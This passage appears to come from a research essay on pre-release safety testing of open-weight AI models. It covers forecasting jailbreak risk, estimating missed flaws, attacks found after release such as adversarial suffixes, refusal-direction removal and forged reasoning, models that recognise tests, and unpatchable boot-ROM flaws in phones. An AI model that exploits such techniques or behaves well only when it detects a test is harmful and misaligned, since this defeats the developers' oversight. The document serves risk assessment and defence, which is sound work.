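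In a hypothetical example, the worst of 100 prompts makes the model fail once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in a thousand. The negative natural logarithm of the failure probability has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 will cause a failure about 3% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 18%. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no failures.

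Jones and colleagues fitted a trend of this kind to the ten highest-scoring prompts in each sample and tested it on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true risk anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. In their main test of the worst prompt, which included samples as small as 100, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low.

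Most of these experiments measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating and grading whole answers. In a smaller test with whole answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

A related method forecasts what happens when an attacker keeps trying the same request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 tries at each of 159 harmful requests and predicted the share that would succeed at least once in 1,000. A naive forecast treats a request that failed 100 times as one that will always fail. It was wrong by 12.04 percentage points on average. Feng and colleagues instead assumed that each request has its own chance of success, which may be tiny but is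 never zero. Their formula is

share after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − share after n tries) × (n/N)^α,

where α, estimated from the test data, describes how quickly the remaining requests give way. If 70% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 88% after 1,000 tries and 98% after 100,000. Differences in difficulty between tasks could also explain some of the slow gains behind OpenAI's estimate of 367 tries for hacking.

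The average error fell to 1.66 points over twelve combinations of attack, model and grader. But the forecast was too low in nine of the twelve, once by six points, so a developer should add a margin. Feng's team also found that a simple attack that randomly alters letters in the prompt did worse than a trained attacker on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini, but better by the fifteenth try. A developer that ranks attacks by a single try may therefore prepare for the wrong one.

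Both methods assume that later prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. The forecasts are therefore useful for estimating how well a known attack will work with more tries, but they can't cover an attack that nobody tested.

### Estimating what testers have missed

When testers do find flaws, they can use the number of repeats to estimate how much they have missed. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German naval ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The Good-Turing estimate is

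chance that the next finding is new ≈ findings seen only once ÷ all findings.

If a contest produces 200 findings and 60 of them describe a flaw that nobody else reported, the estimated chance that the next finding will be new is roughly 60/200, or 30%. Any of the 200 could have arrived last, and the last one would have been new only if it were one of those 60, since the other 140 describe flaws that someone else also reported. At 30%, the organisers have good reason to continue.

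The estimate doesn't show how many undiscovered flaws there are or how serious they are. A 30% chance could come from a few fairly common flaws or from thousands of rare ones. The 30% is also the chance per finding, not per try. If the 200 findings took 20,000 tries, the chance that the next try reveals a new flaw is 60/20,000, or 0.3%.

Rewards can bias the estimate in either direction. If a contest pays for every success, entrants may submit another 800 copies of a known jailbreak. The estimate then falls from 30% to 6% (60/1,000), although the testers have learned nothing more about the model. If the contest pays only for new findings, entrants leave out the repeats, and the estimate is too high. The judges also have to decide when two findings are the same flaw. If they treat every change of wording as a new flaw, almost everything will look unique.

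In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to software after noticing that ecologists face the same problem when counting insect species in a rainforest. To estimate the risk in a program with no known flaws, he counted rare behaviours, such as paths through the code that only one input had taken. He found the estimates worked reasonably well on six programs, even with a fuzzer that learned from its results. His later work with Liyanage and Wüstholz was much less reassuring about such fuzzers. A language model also has no obvious equivalent of a path through code, so a developer whose testers have found nothing can't easily use this version of the estimate.

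The opposite error, an estimate that is too high, occurs when discoveries come in clusters. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program in which the hundredth test enters a new area and reaches more than 1,000 pieces of code for the first time. The usual estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Counting the tests that found something unique, instead of the unique things, brings the estimate to 0.03. Likewise, if the 60 unique flaws in the contest came from only 12 of 200 reports, the chance that the next report contains something new is closer to 6% than 30%.

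### Anderson's argument, with corrected numbers

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security researcher Ross Anderson argues that a developer can test far more than any attacker and still often lose. He imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker, Paddy, can test for 1,000 hours a year, while Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, has 10 million hours of testing a year. Paddy needs only one bug, but to stop him Brian has to find that same bug first.

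With a million bugs to find, a tester discovers about one every 1,000 hours, so Paddy, who tests for 1,000 hours a year, averages one a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 in the same year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. These numbers do not follow from Anderson's assumptions. In his 10 million hours of testing, Brian would find about 10,000 bugs and have a 1% chance of having found Paddy's. He would need 100 million hours to reach Anderson's figures.

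The correction strengthens the argument. At 10 million hours a year, Brian has only about a 10% chance of finding Paddy's bug within ten years, whereas Anderson says he will have found it by then. By the rule of three, Brian would need 3 billion hours, or 300 years, to be 95% sure of finding it.

Flaws in a language model are often less separate than bugs in a program. A jailbreak usually works with many wordings and for many requests, so it is better to think of it as a region of possible inputs. The regions of different jailbreaks can overlap. The table shows what happens if there are fewer, larger flaws but Paddy still finds one a year on average.

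| Number of flaws | Average hours to find a particular one | Chance that Brian finds Paddy's within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 1% |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | Over 99.99% |

Anderson's argument therefore holds only for small flaws, because a well-funded defender will almost certainly find the large ones. Models probably have both, since one attack in the Gray Swan contest worked on more than half of the tasks with one model, while other attacks were much narrower. Heavy testing would then let the defender remove the large flaws, leaving attackers to search for the small ones.

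A developer can roughly estimate how many flaws remain unfound by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30 and 24 are common to both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24, or 50. Together they have found 46, so about four remain. If only six are common to both, the estimated total is 200 and about 136 remain. This method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are easier and both teams find those, the estimate will be too low.

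Even in the bottom row of the table, Brian has to repair what he finds. Retraining on a few examples may close only part of a region, and an attacker may reach the same dangerous answer through another region that overlaps it. In Anderson's example he can keep testing and repairing for ten years, but the developer of an open-weight model has to finish before the freeze.

Anderson suggests some solutions. One repair might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) could do for a common type of memory error. Designers could also make the security-critical part so small that testers can find all its bugs. The nearest equivalent for an open-weight model is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that a jailbreak has less to expose.

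### Models that recognise a test

These calculations also assume that a model behaves in tests as it will in use. Bengio and colleagues warned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models distinguishing tests from real use had become more common. Durner's contest entry offers some evidence of this in gpt-oss-20b, but a single entry doesn't show how often it happens with other models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists the ability to game monitoring after release among the flaws that can spread from a base model to the products built on it.

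If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them, only 1,000 of 10,000 clean tries are evidence of how it behaves in use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If it recognises every test, clean results set no bound, however many tries the testers make.

The main danger for an open-weight release is that a model could score badly on a test of biology or hacking and then do better for an attacker. Malicious fine-tuning helps because it rewards the model for doing its best, though it may not bring out everything the model can do. Testers can also take questions from real use, as Jones and colleagues suggest for forecasting, and run each task with and without signs that it is a test. A large difference between the two scores would be a reason to distrust the clean results.

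### A stopping rule stated in advance

Medical researchers often decide before a trial what result would make them reconsider it. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the plan for a trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment, set a limit of 4% for serious adverse events. The investigators would review the trial as soon as the data implied a 90% probability that the true rate was higher. Five events among 62 to 79 patients, for example, would trigger a review. Software testers use similar rules to decide when to end a search. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches of a program in 15 minutes.

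The developer of an open-weight model needs a rule for ending the tests and another for withholding the weights. Otherwise it can stop testing whenever the results look good. The number of tries should allow for dangerous answers that the grader misses and for tests that the model recognises:

tries needed = 3 ÷ (target bound × share of successes the grader notices × share of tests the model does not recognise).

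For a bound of 0.01%, a grader that notices 80% and a model that recognises half the tests, that comes to 3 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.8 × 0.5), or 75,000 tries. The developer would have to estimate both shares, and should choose cautious figures. It could then give an outside reviewer the following rule before testing begins:

1. Two teams attack the frozen weights separately, using a copy without refusals. A serious success is an answer that gives more dangerous help than a limit set beforehand.
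2. For each class of attack on the list, the teams continue until they have made 75,000 varied tries without a serious success. Fewer than 5% of their less serious findings must also be ones that appeared only once.
3. One confirmed serious success stops the release. If the developer changes the weights, every count returns to zero.
4. If the planned release date arrives before the teams have met these conditions, the weights stay private.

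The numbers are examples, and expensive attacks would need different ones. Even if all 360 of *TamperBench*'s fine-tuning runs on a model failed, and their settings were a random sample of what attackers would try, the bound would be about 0.8%. A count of failed runs would therefore prove very little about fine-tuning, so the rule for it should specify the attacker's budget and require a thorough search for the most effective attack settings within that budget.

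## Attacks invented after the weights are fixed

Testers can apply a stopping rule only to the classes of attack they know about. After the weights are fixed, other people keep inventing attacks, and every downloaded copy is exposed to them. Past releases give some idea of how well the tests used at the time would have caught later attacks.

### What testers could have found at the time

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Days later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a program that searches for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. One such text made Llama-2-7B-Chat, the smallest chat version, comply with 84% of 100 harmful requests that were not used in the search.

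Meta's testers couldn't have used this program, but they could have tried older ones. The paper compared three, two of which succeeded on no more than 1% of the same requests. The third, AutoPrompt, reached 35%, though with help from other parts of the new method. A tester who happened to choose AutoPrompt might have learned that the model was vulnerable, but not how vulnerable. Testers could also have reasonably skipped automated search, because some researchers had reported that they couldn't get it to work reliably.

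Eleven months later, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. They found that refusal depended largely on one direction in the activations, a particular pattern of change in the numbers a model computes as it runs. Suppressing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Someone with the weights can make the suppression permanent without any training or examples of harmful answers, and abliteration grew out of this finding.

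On 159 harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks had succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 0.1% of the time. With the refusal direction removed, the model complied with 22.6% of the requests when given Meta's default safety instructions and 79.9% without them. An attacker who runs the model himself can leave those instructions out.

| Model | Released | Later attack or method | Published | Measured effect |
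|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | July 2023 | Automated search for adversarial text | July 2023 | 84% compliance, against 35% for the best older search |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | July 2023 | Removal of the refusal direction | June 2024 | 79.9% compliance without default instructions, 22.6% with them |
| Qwen 7B (chat version) | 2023 | Removal of the refusal direction | June 2024 | 79.2% compliance, against 28.4% for human-written jailbreaks |
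| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | Further training, then extra search while answering | April 2026 | 63.5% of coding tasks solved after training, 71.2% with the search |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Text that imitates the model's own reasoning | Contest in 2025, paper in 2026 | Over 80% compliance, against at most 4% for standard jailbreaks |

The studies used different requests and graders, so the percentages can't be compared between rows. The table also includes only methods that worked, so it doesn't show how often a released model withstands later attacks. But in three of the four cases that involve refusals, testers who relied on human-written or standard jailbreaks would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance to attack. They would have overestimated Qwen's by less, because human-written jailbreaks already worked on it more than a quarter of the time.

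Testers could have discovered in 2023 that fine-tuning could remove Llama 2's refusals. Fine-tuning was already routine, and Meta had used it to teach the model to refuse. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of red-teaming for Llama 2 and Llama 3 do not mention any such tampering.

### How newer models fare

Developers have had several years to respond to these attacks, and the results are mixed. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families. The three safest were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. The paper takes this as evidence that models are safer when they reason about a request before answering. Automated search was still among the main attacks that worked on modern models, along with role-play and hidden instructions.

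Five months before the paper appeared in January 2026, entrants in OpenAI's contest got past gpt-oss-20b's refusals by forging its reasoning. The model's reasoning seems to have made it safer against familiar attacks, but it also gave attackers something new to imitate. A high place in such a ranking is good evidence that a model resists the attacks the researchers ran, but weaker evidence that it will resist new ones.

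Alibaba released Qwen3-8B almost a year after Arditi's team published its finding, but researchers could still identify a refusal direction in it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted refusal directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to study how the two models handle questions about dangerous knowledge.

Later work suggests that refusal depends on more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those where a model objects to the content and those where it is unable to help. Each kind had its own direction, although the directions shared a common core, and some components of refusal remained when the researchers removed a direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes two 2025 studies that also support a more complex account. One found families of directions that can control refusal. The other found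 that a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

If a model still refuses some requests after a tester removes one direction, those refusals are not necessarily durable. They may depend on components that nobody had identified at the time of the test, and a later paper may show how to remove those too.

### Cheaper and better training

Attackers also benefit when training becomes cheaper. Suppose the malicious fine-tuning a developer simulates costs $1 million at release, and the cost halves every year. After three years it costs $125,000, less than the professional team in the Kimi K3 example spent renting chips for a month. The test result would still accurately describe what the training achieves, but many more people could afford the training. A developer that sets a budget for its simulated attacker should therefore use the prices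 it expects in several years.

Better methods can also get more out of the same weights. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) took Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model with 30 billion weights that Alibaba had released a year earlier, and trained it to repair real software. The model then solved 63.5% of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. With the same agent program, o3, the closed model that OpenAI used as its yardstick for releasing gpt-oss, solved 58.4%.

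That doesn't make the small model better than o3 in general, because its training concentrated on this kind of task. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested another specially trained model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, which beat its base model when both worked inside an agent program but not when they worked without one. This gives a company that wants a good all-round programming assistant a reason to be wary of benchmark scores. It is less reassuring about attackers, who may need only one narrow skill.

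With the larger model, SWE-TRACE beat earlier training methods on models of similar size by only 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. With a model of 4 billion weights, it beat the previous best by 5.5 points. Small models are also the cheapest to retrain, so developers have particular reason not to assume that a small model will stay as weak as it was at release.

### Better tools around the same weights

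People can make a model more capable without changing its weights at all. They can give it a web browser, have it check its own work, or let it try many answers and choose the best. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed such methods together with some that involve fine-tuning. To compare them, they asked how much more computing a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement:

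compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed to match the improved model ÷ training compute actually used.

Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the improvement was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. Most of the methods in the review were equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase. Where they required fine-tuning, it typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training, although some methods increased the compute needed to run the model by up to 100 times.

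These figures are out of date, and they were rough even in 2023. Davidson and colleagues took their data from papers by other researchers, who had an incentive to choose tests that made their methods look good. Attackers also can no longer add some of the gains, because developers now build them in before release. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason step by step and use a browser.

Newer measurements still show substantial gains. *SWE-TRACE* trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, then added a search that guides the model while it works. The search left the weights unchanged and raised the model's score from 63.5% to 71.2%. It added only 1.8 points for the model with 4 billion weights. Davidson's team had also observed that larger models often benefit more from such methods, so the best open models may have the most left to gain after release.

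Changing the agent program can matter as much. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent programs, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified with a minimal program and 63.7% with Anthropic's own. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found a similar advantage for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models when they ran in their makers' programs. The models also explored, searched and ran code about one and a half to two times as much there.

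Results for recent open-weight models vary more. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three of them with three agent programs each. The choice of program changed the score by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but both solved at least 95% of the tasks with every program and had little room to improve. For Thinking Machines' Inkling, the difference was 7.5 points. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with the worst program and 32 with the best. A developer that tested Inkling with only the worst program would have missed a third of the hard tasks it could solve.

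Running a model in an agent program can lower its score as well as raise it. SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 39.62 in an agent program with at most ten steps, 63.51 with 75 steps, and 66.57 without the program. For a smaller version of the model, the program raised the score from 5.85 to 24.51. Before release, testers should therefore try several agent programs, allow plenty of steps, and also test the model without a program.

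Most of these comparisons are between programs available at the same time, so they don't show how fast agent software improves. They are also about programming, which has much in common with hacking but little with laboratory work. Still, attackers may not have to write better software themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which starts with very simple tools and rewrites its own program while working on a task, without changing the model. The survey also calls for stronger checks that such gains aren't just skill at one benchmark.

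### How far fine-tuning tests cover future jailbreaks

A developer could reply that it doesn't need to predict new jailbreaks if it has already fine-tuned a copy of the model to refuse nothing and found that copy safe enough. On this view, no future prompt should make matters worse, because a prompt can only remove refusals.

This is a good argument for knowledge that is already in the weights. OpenAI reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero before it measured what the model knew about biology. Contest entrants later found that forged reasoning got past the refusals, but this gave people another way to reach answers that OpenAI's testers had already seen and scored, so the company had no reason to revise its worst-case estimate. The experiments by Che's team also support the argument, since fine-tuning nearly always matched or beat the best input attack.

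However, besides removing refusals, a prompt can help a model use what it knows, as when someone includes a few solved examples. Che's team found a small case of this in the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any unlearning. The best input attack raised its score on dangerous biology from 70% to 75%, while the best tampering attack reached only 71%. The researchers had tuned the input attacks on 64 questions from the same test, whereas the harmful fine-tuning used biology papers, which may explain the difference. Still, the result shows that a fine-tuned copy's score is not always an upper limit on what input attacks can achieve.

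The argument is even weaker for tools that did not exist at the time of the test. OpenAI's result covers a future jailbreak that makes the model answer a question directly, but not a future agent program that handles a long attack better than the simple tools its testers used. Wallace and colleagues list specialised software and combinations with other language models among the factors that might have raised the scores.

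New data also limits what testers can check before release. Someone who retrains gpt-oss in 2027 can use research papers, software flaws and worked solutions that did not exist in 2025, as well as training examples written by a newer model. Testers can simulate an attacker with more data than they expect a real one to have today, but they can't train on documents that have not been written yet.

A bank that runs an unaltered model also learns very little about its chatbot from fine-tuning tests. Nearly every open model fails them, so the results don't help the bank choose between two models. The bank needs to know how well its installed version will resist jailbreaks and hidden instructions, including those that people discover next year.

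Open weights make such attacks easier to prepare. In 2023, Zou and colleagues developed adversarial text on downloadable models and then tried it on hosted ones. With GPT-4, at least one of several texts worked on 46.9% of harmful requests, compared with 8.0% when the requests were sent without added text. With Claude 2, the texts worked on only 2.1%. These attacks had to carry over from one model to another. Someone attacking a bank's open-weight chatbot can instead practise on an identical copy, where the bank won't see the failed attempts. The bank may still stop the attack if it has added a filter or limits on what the chatbot can do.

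A developer that has fine-tuned a copy of the model should therefore also attack the unaltered version, to protect the people who will rely on it.

### Leaving a margin for later gains

Since some later gains are unpredictable, a developer can leave room for them. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measurement of dangerous capability as a lower bound and taking protective measures before a model reaches the level that causes concern. They call the gap between the level that triggers these measures and the level of concern a safety buffer. They add that the buffer may be smaller if developers monitor how people use the model and block risky improvements. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this after release, so its buffer should be larger.

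As an invented example, suppose that experts consider a score of 60 out of 100 on some test too dangerous for public weights. After malicious fine-tuning, a model scores 48, and the testers think that measurement error could have made this up to 3 points too low. The time until the model crosses the threshold is

years = (threshold − score − possible error) ÷ expected yearly gain.

The threshold is 60, the model scores 48, and 3 points are set aside for error, which leaves the developer 9 points of room. If better tools, prompts and training methods add 3 points a year, the model reaches the threshold in three years. At 1.5 points a year it takes six years, and at 6 points a year it takes 18 months. A developer that wants a model to stay below the threshold for five years at 3 points a year needs 15 points of room in addition to the 3 for error. It would have to withhold any model that scores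 above 42, including this one.

Whether the gains shrink over time matters as much as their size in the first year. If they stay at 4 points a year, the model crosses the threshold in two years and three months. If they start at 4 points and halve each year, they total less than 8 points however long people keep trying, and the model never crosses it. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when people combine several methods for the same task, but they had too little data to measure this.

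Real margins can be small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's test of practical biology knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points below the company's best closed model, and that the leading models were within five points of human experts. The experts' score was not OpenAI's threshold for "High", and matching experts on one test doesn't make a model dangerous. But if a company did use that score as its limit, a five-point margin would last only two and a half years at a gain of 2 points a year.

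Downloaded copies don't expire, so the developer also has to choose how many years the margin should last. It could aim for the time defenders need to prepare, for example until DNA suppliers screen all their orders. Stronger open models may well make this one irrelevant soon, but if every developer relies on that, small increases in risk can add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

Making the test easier to fail also builds in a margin. Davidson's team cites a 2023 Anthropic policy under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached the threshold once it passed half the tasks. This suits open-weight models because an attacker can retry as often as he likes. It offers less protection against new tools that let a model do tasks it had never managed.

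Developers could replace some of the guesswork by measuring how much scores rise after release. Each year, OpenAI could apply the best new tools and training methods to gpt-oss-120b, repeat the 2025 tests, and publish the increase. Several years of such results from several companies would give a much better estimate of the yearly gain than comparisons between agent programs do. Until then, a developer could at least check whether its margin is at least as large as the gains already recorded. The 9-point margin in the example would cover one gain of 7.7 points, the amount that extra search added to the retrained Qwen model, but not two.

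## What unpatchable boot code in phones and consoles shows

Makers of phones, computers and game consoles have been selling products with parts they can't repair for much longer than AI developers have. Nearly every such device has a boot ROM, the first code its processor runs at startup, which is built into the chip and can't be changed by software updates. Researchers have found serious flaws in several boot ROMs years after the chips went on sale. These cases give some idea of how much makers miss even when they know they can't correct it later, and what they can still do once a flaw is found.

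### Why the first code never changes

An iPhone's boot ROM contains a public key, a long number it uses to check that Apple has signed the next program, iBoot, before running it. iBoot then checks the core of the operating system in the same way, according to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*. Nothing checks the boot ROM itself, which Apple describes as "implicitly trusted". An attacker who takes it over can load an altered iBoot, which can load an altered operating system. Even flawless later checks would not prevent this, because the attacker has replaced the programs that would have run them.

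If makers could update the boot ROM, anyone with a powerful enough attack could also install their own patches and bypass the security checks, according to Katherine Temkin, who reported a flaw in Nvidia's chips and is quoted in Kotaku Australia. Some fixed code is also unavoidable, because a chip that accepts patches needs code to check that they are genuine. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues hardware and software weaknesses, notes that parts of this checking code will always be unpatchable.

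### Flaws in Apple, Nvidia and Intel chips

In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of older Apple devices. The boot ROM kept using memory after releasing it for other purposes, so an attacker could put their own data there. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion's advisory for the vulnerability centre CERT/CC lists every iPhone from the 4S to the X as affected, along with some iPads, watches and other devices. Apple released products with the affected chips between 2011 and 2017, according to MacSurfer's *New Checkm8 jailbreak released for all iOS devices running A5 to A11 chips*, so devices with the flaw had been on sale for about eight years.

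An attacker needed to have the device in hand, connect it to a computer and start it in a recovery mode called DFU. Restarting the device removed the attacker's changes. Without the owner's PIN or fingerprint, the attacker couldn't read data protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. Hatleback and colleagues knew of no practical repair and wrote that only replacing the device would guarantee safety.

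Apple's A12 chip, released in 2018, did not have the flaw that checkm8 exploits. But *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), by the security firm Trail of Bits, pointed out that Apple was still selling the vulnerable iPhone 8 when checkm8 appeared. Apple limited the damage on some phones already sold by adding a protection in a later layer. The team behind checkra1n, a tool based on checkm8, reported that under iOS 14 the Secure Enclave crashed the device if it received a request to decrypt the owner's data after the device had started in DFU mode. The team later used another flaw to disable this protection on two of the older chips.

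Nvidia's flaw was in the Tegra chips used in the Nintendo Switch and other products. Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, traced it to the boot ROM code that answers USB requests in recovery mode. For a few kinds of request, this code copied as much data as the connected computer had asked for, even if the correct answer was only two bytes long. The excess data overwrote memory that controlled what the chip did next. The chip checked signatures on recovery commands, but an attacker could take control before that check.

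The boot ROM also lacked several common protections against this kind of error, apparently because its designers wanted to keep the code simple and save space. A smaller program has fewer places for mistakes, but leaving out defences to save space can make it more fragile.

The Jetson TX1, a module with one of the affected chips, came out in November 2015, according to Naked Security. The flaw became public in April 2018. In its *Security Notice* (2018), Nvidia stressed that an attacker needed physical access to the USB connection and said it knew of no malicious use.

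Nvidia designed the chip so that a factory could make small corrections to its boot code. The factory burns the corrections into fuses, tiny components that can be set only once, and the chip substitutes the corrected instructions for the faulty ones as it starts, according to Switchbrew's *Fuses*. Before the device leaves, the factory also burns a fuse that blocks further corrections. Nintendo could therefore fix only newly made consoles, according to MITRE's *TID-220*.

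Cisco (2018), which used the TX1 in some of its own products, protected them with a software update that permanently disabled recovery mode. The faulty code remained in the chip, but an attacker could no longer reach it. As a result, Cisco's customers lost a way to recover a broken device.

The third flaw, CVE-2019-0090, was in Intel's Converged Security and Management Engine, a small processor inside the company's chipsets that handles encryption keys and other security tasks. Ermolov's *Intel x86 Root of Trust* reports that other components could briefly write to the engine's memory during start-up, when that memory already held the tables that control how the engine uses it. An attacker could take over the engine by changing those tables.

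Intel learned of the problem from a partner and published an advisory in May 2019. Ermolov's employer, the security company Positive Technologies, later found it independently and announced in March 2020 that it affected most Intel chipsets of the previous five years, SecurityWeek reported. Intel could update the engine's main software but not its boot ROM. It released mitigations and said, in a statement published in Lilly's *This Intel CPU Security Flaw Is Impossible To Fix*, that an attacker would need specialised hardware and physical access. The researchers believed some attacks would not require physical access, according to TechCentral.ie's *Intel CSME flaw is unpatchable, researchers warn*.

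Ermolov was most concerned about a key that all Intel chipsets of one generation shared. In Engadget's *Researchers discover that Intel chips have an unfixable security flaw* (2020), he warned that anyone who extracted it could forge hardware identities and decrypt data on hard disks. He thought extraction was only a matter of time. In *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders*, his company, Positive Technologies, advised customers to stop using disk encryption that relied on the engine, or to consider moving to tenth-generation or later processors.

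### New flaws in the repaired chips

When checkm8 came out, Trail of Bits urged journalists, activists and politicians to switch to an iPhone with an A12 or later chip. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an attack on the boot ROM of the A12 and A13. It combines a bug in the USB controller with a weakness in how Apple configured the device, according to SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*. The attack worked even though both chips have pointer authentication, a defence against attackers who try to redirect a running program.

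The attacker again needs physical access, and the exploit doesn't directly open the owner's files. Apple responded that its devices have several layers of security and that chips from the A14 onwards are not affected. It had issued no advisory by 19 June, the day after the researchers published working code, according to Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*. The following month, the forensics company Elcomsoft announced in *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* that it was building the exploit into its tools for extracting data from phones.

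Nvidia's Tegra X2 chip was believed to be free of the flaw in the Nintendo Switch, but a researcher later extracted the X2's boot ROM from a Magic Leap headset and found a different unpatchable flaw in its USB recovery mode, Red Hot Cyber reported.

| Flaw | First affected products | Disclosure | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| checkm8 (Apple A5 to A11) | 2011 | September 2019 | About 8 years |
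| Nvidia Tegra | November 2015 or earlier | April 2018 | At least 2 years 5 months |
| Intel security engine | About 2015 | May 2019 | About 4 years |
| usbliter8 (Apple A12 and A13) | 2018 | June 2026 | Nearly 8 years |

Someone may have discovered and used these flaws before they became public. Temkin set a deadline for publication partly because another group was already planning to sell a similar attack on the Switch. The table also leaves out boot ROMs in which nobody has found a flaw, so it doesn't show how often makers get this code right. But it does suggest that a first year without a publicly reported flaw is poor evidence that a product has none.

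Trail of Bits' advice was still good, because anyone who followed it in 2019 had nearly seven years before a public attack on the new chip's boot ROM appeared. The new chip was better, but fixing one flaw had not shown that it had no others.

The Apple and Nvidia flaws all involved code that accepts data over USB in a recovery mode. According to Pipeline, Kaspersky found another flaw in the emergency recovery mode of a Qualcomm chip, and Qualcomm acknowledged it in April 2025. A recovery mode has to accept data from an outside computer before most of the device's defences are running. The risk therefore depends on how much of the unpatchable code handles input from outside the device, as well as on how much unpatchable code there is.

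### Proofs, spare slots and their limits

Small programs with a written specification are good candidates for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the code obeys a rule for every possible input. For the copying step that went wrong in Nvidia's boot ROM, the rule might be

bytes copied ≤ bytes available.

The faulty code breaks this rule whenever the other computer asks for more than the chip has to send, so an attempted proof would have failed and pointed to the mistake. Testers who sent only ordinary requests could have missed it.

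A proof covers only the rules and components that engineers include in it. The usbliter8 attack relied partly on the USB controller, so if engineers had assumed in their proof that the controller worked correctly, they could have missed the problem. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11835* describes a flaw in Caliptra, a root of trust for chips. An attacker who already controlled another component could change software after the boot ROM had checked it but before the chip loaded it, and the chip would still report that it was running the original. Engineers could prove that the signature check was correct and still overlook this timing flaw.

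Makers can also design boot code to allow corrections after sale. naehrdine (2021) explains in *Broadcom Bluetooth* that certain Broadcom chips can redirect up to 256 places in their boot ROM to newer code in ordinary memory. Once a maker has used them all, it has to choose which flaws to leave open. If the chip doesn't check signatures on the corrections, outsiders can also use this mechanism to change how the chip behaves. MITRE rates both fuse corrections and patches loaded at start-up as only moderately effective.

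### How far the comparison with weights holds

Temkin could identify the faulty line of Nvidia's code and the rule of the USB standard it broke. When gpt-oss-120b answers a request it should have refused, nobody can identify one of its roughly 120 billion weights as the mistake. There is also no specification that gives the right answer to every request. A developer can write that a model must not help anyone make a biological weapon, but experts may disagree about whether a particular answer helps, and there is no known way to prove that a model follows such a rule for all inputs.

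Apple, Nvidia and Intel missed serious flaws in boot code, which is much easier to check than an AI model, so developers of open-weight models should expect to miss more. But they may learn of their mistakes sooner, because anyone can examine published weights from the first day, while researchers usually have to extract a boot ROM from a chip before they can study it. The automated attack on Llama 2 appeared within days of the model's release.

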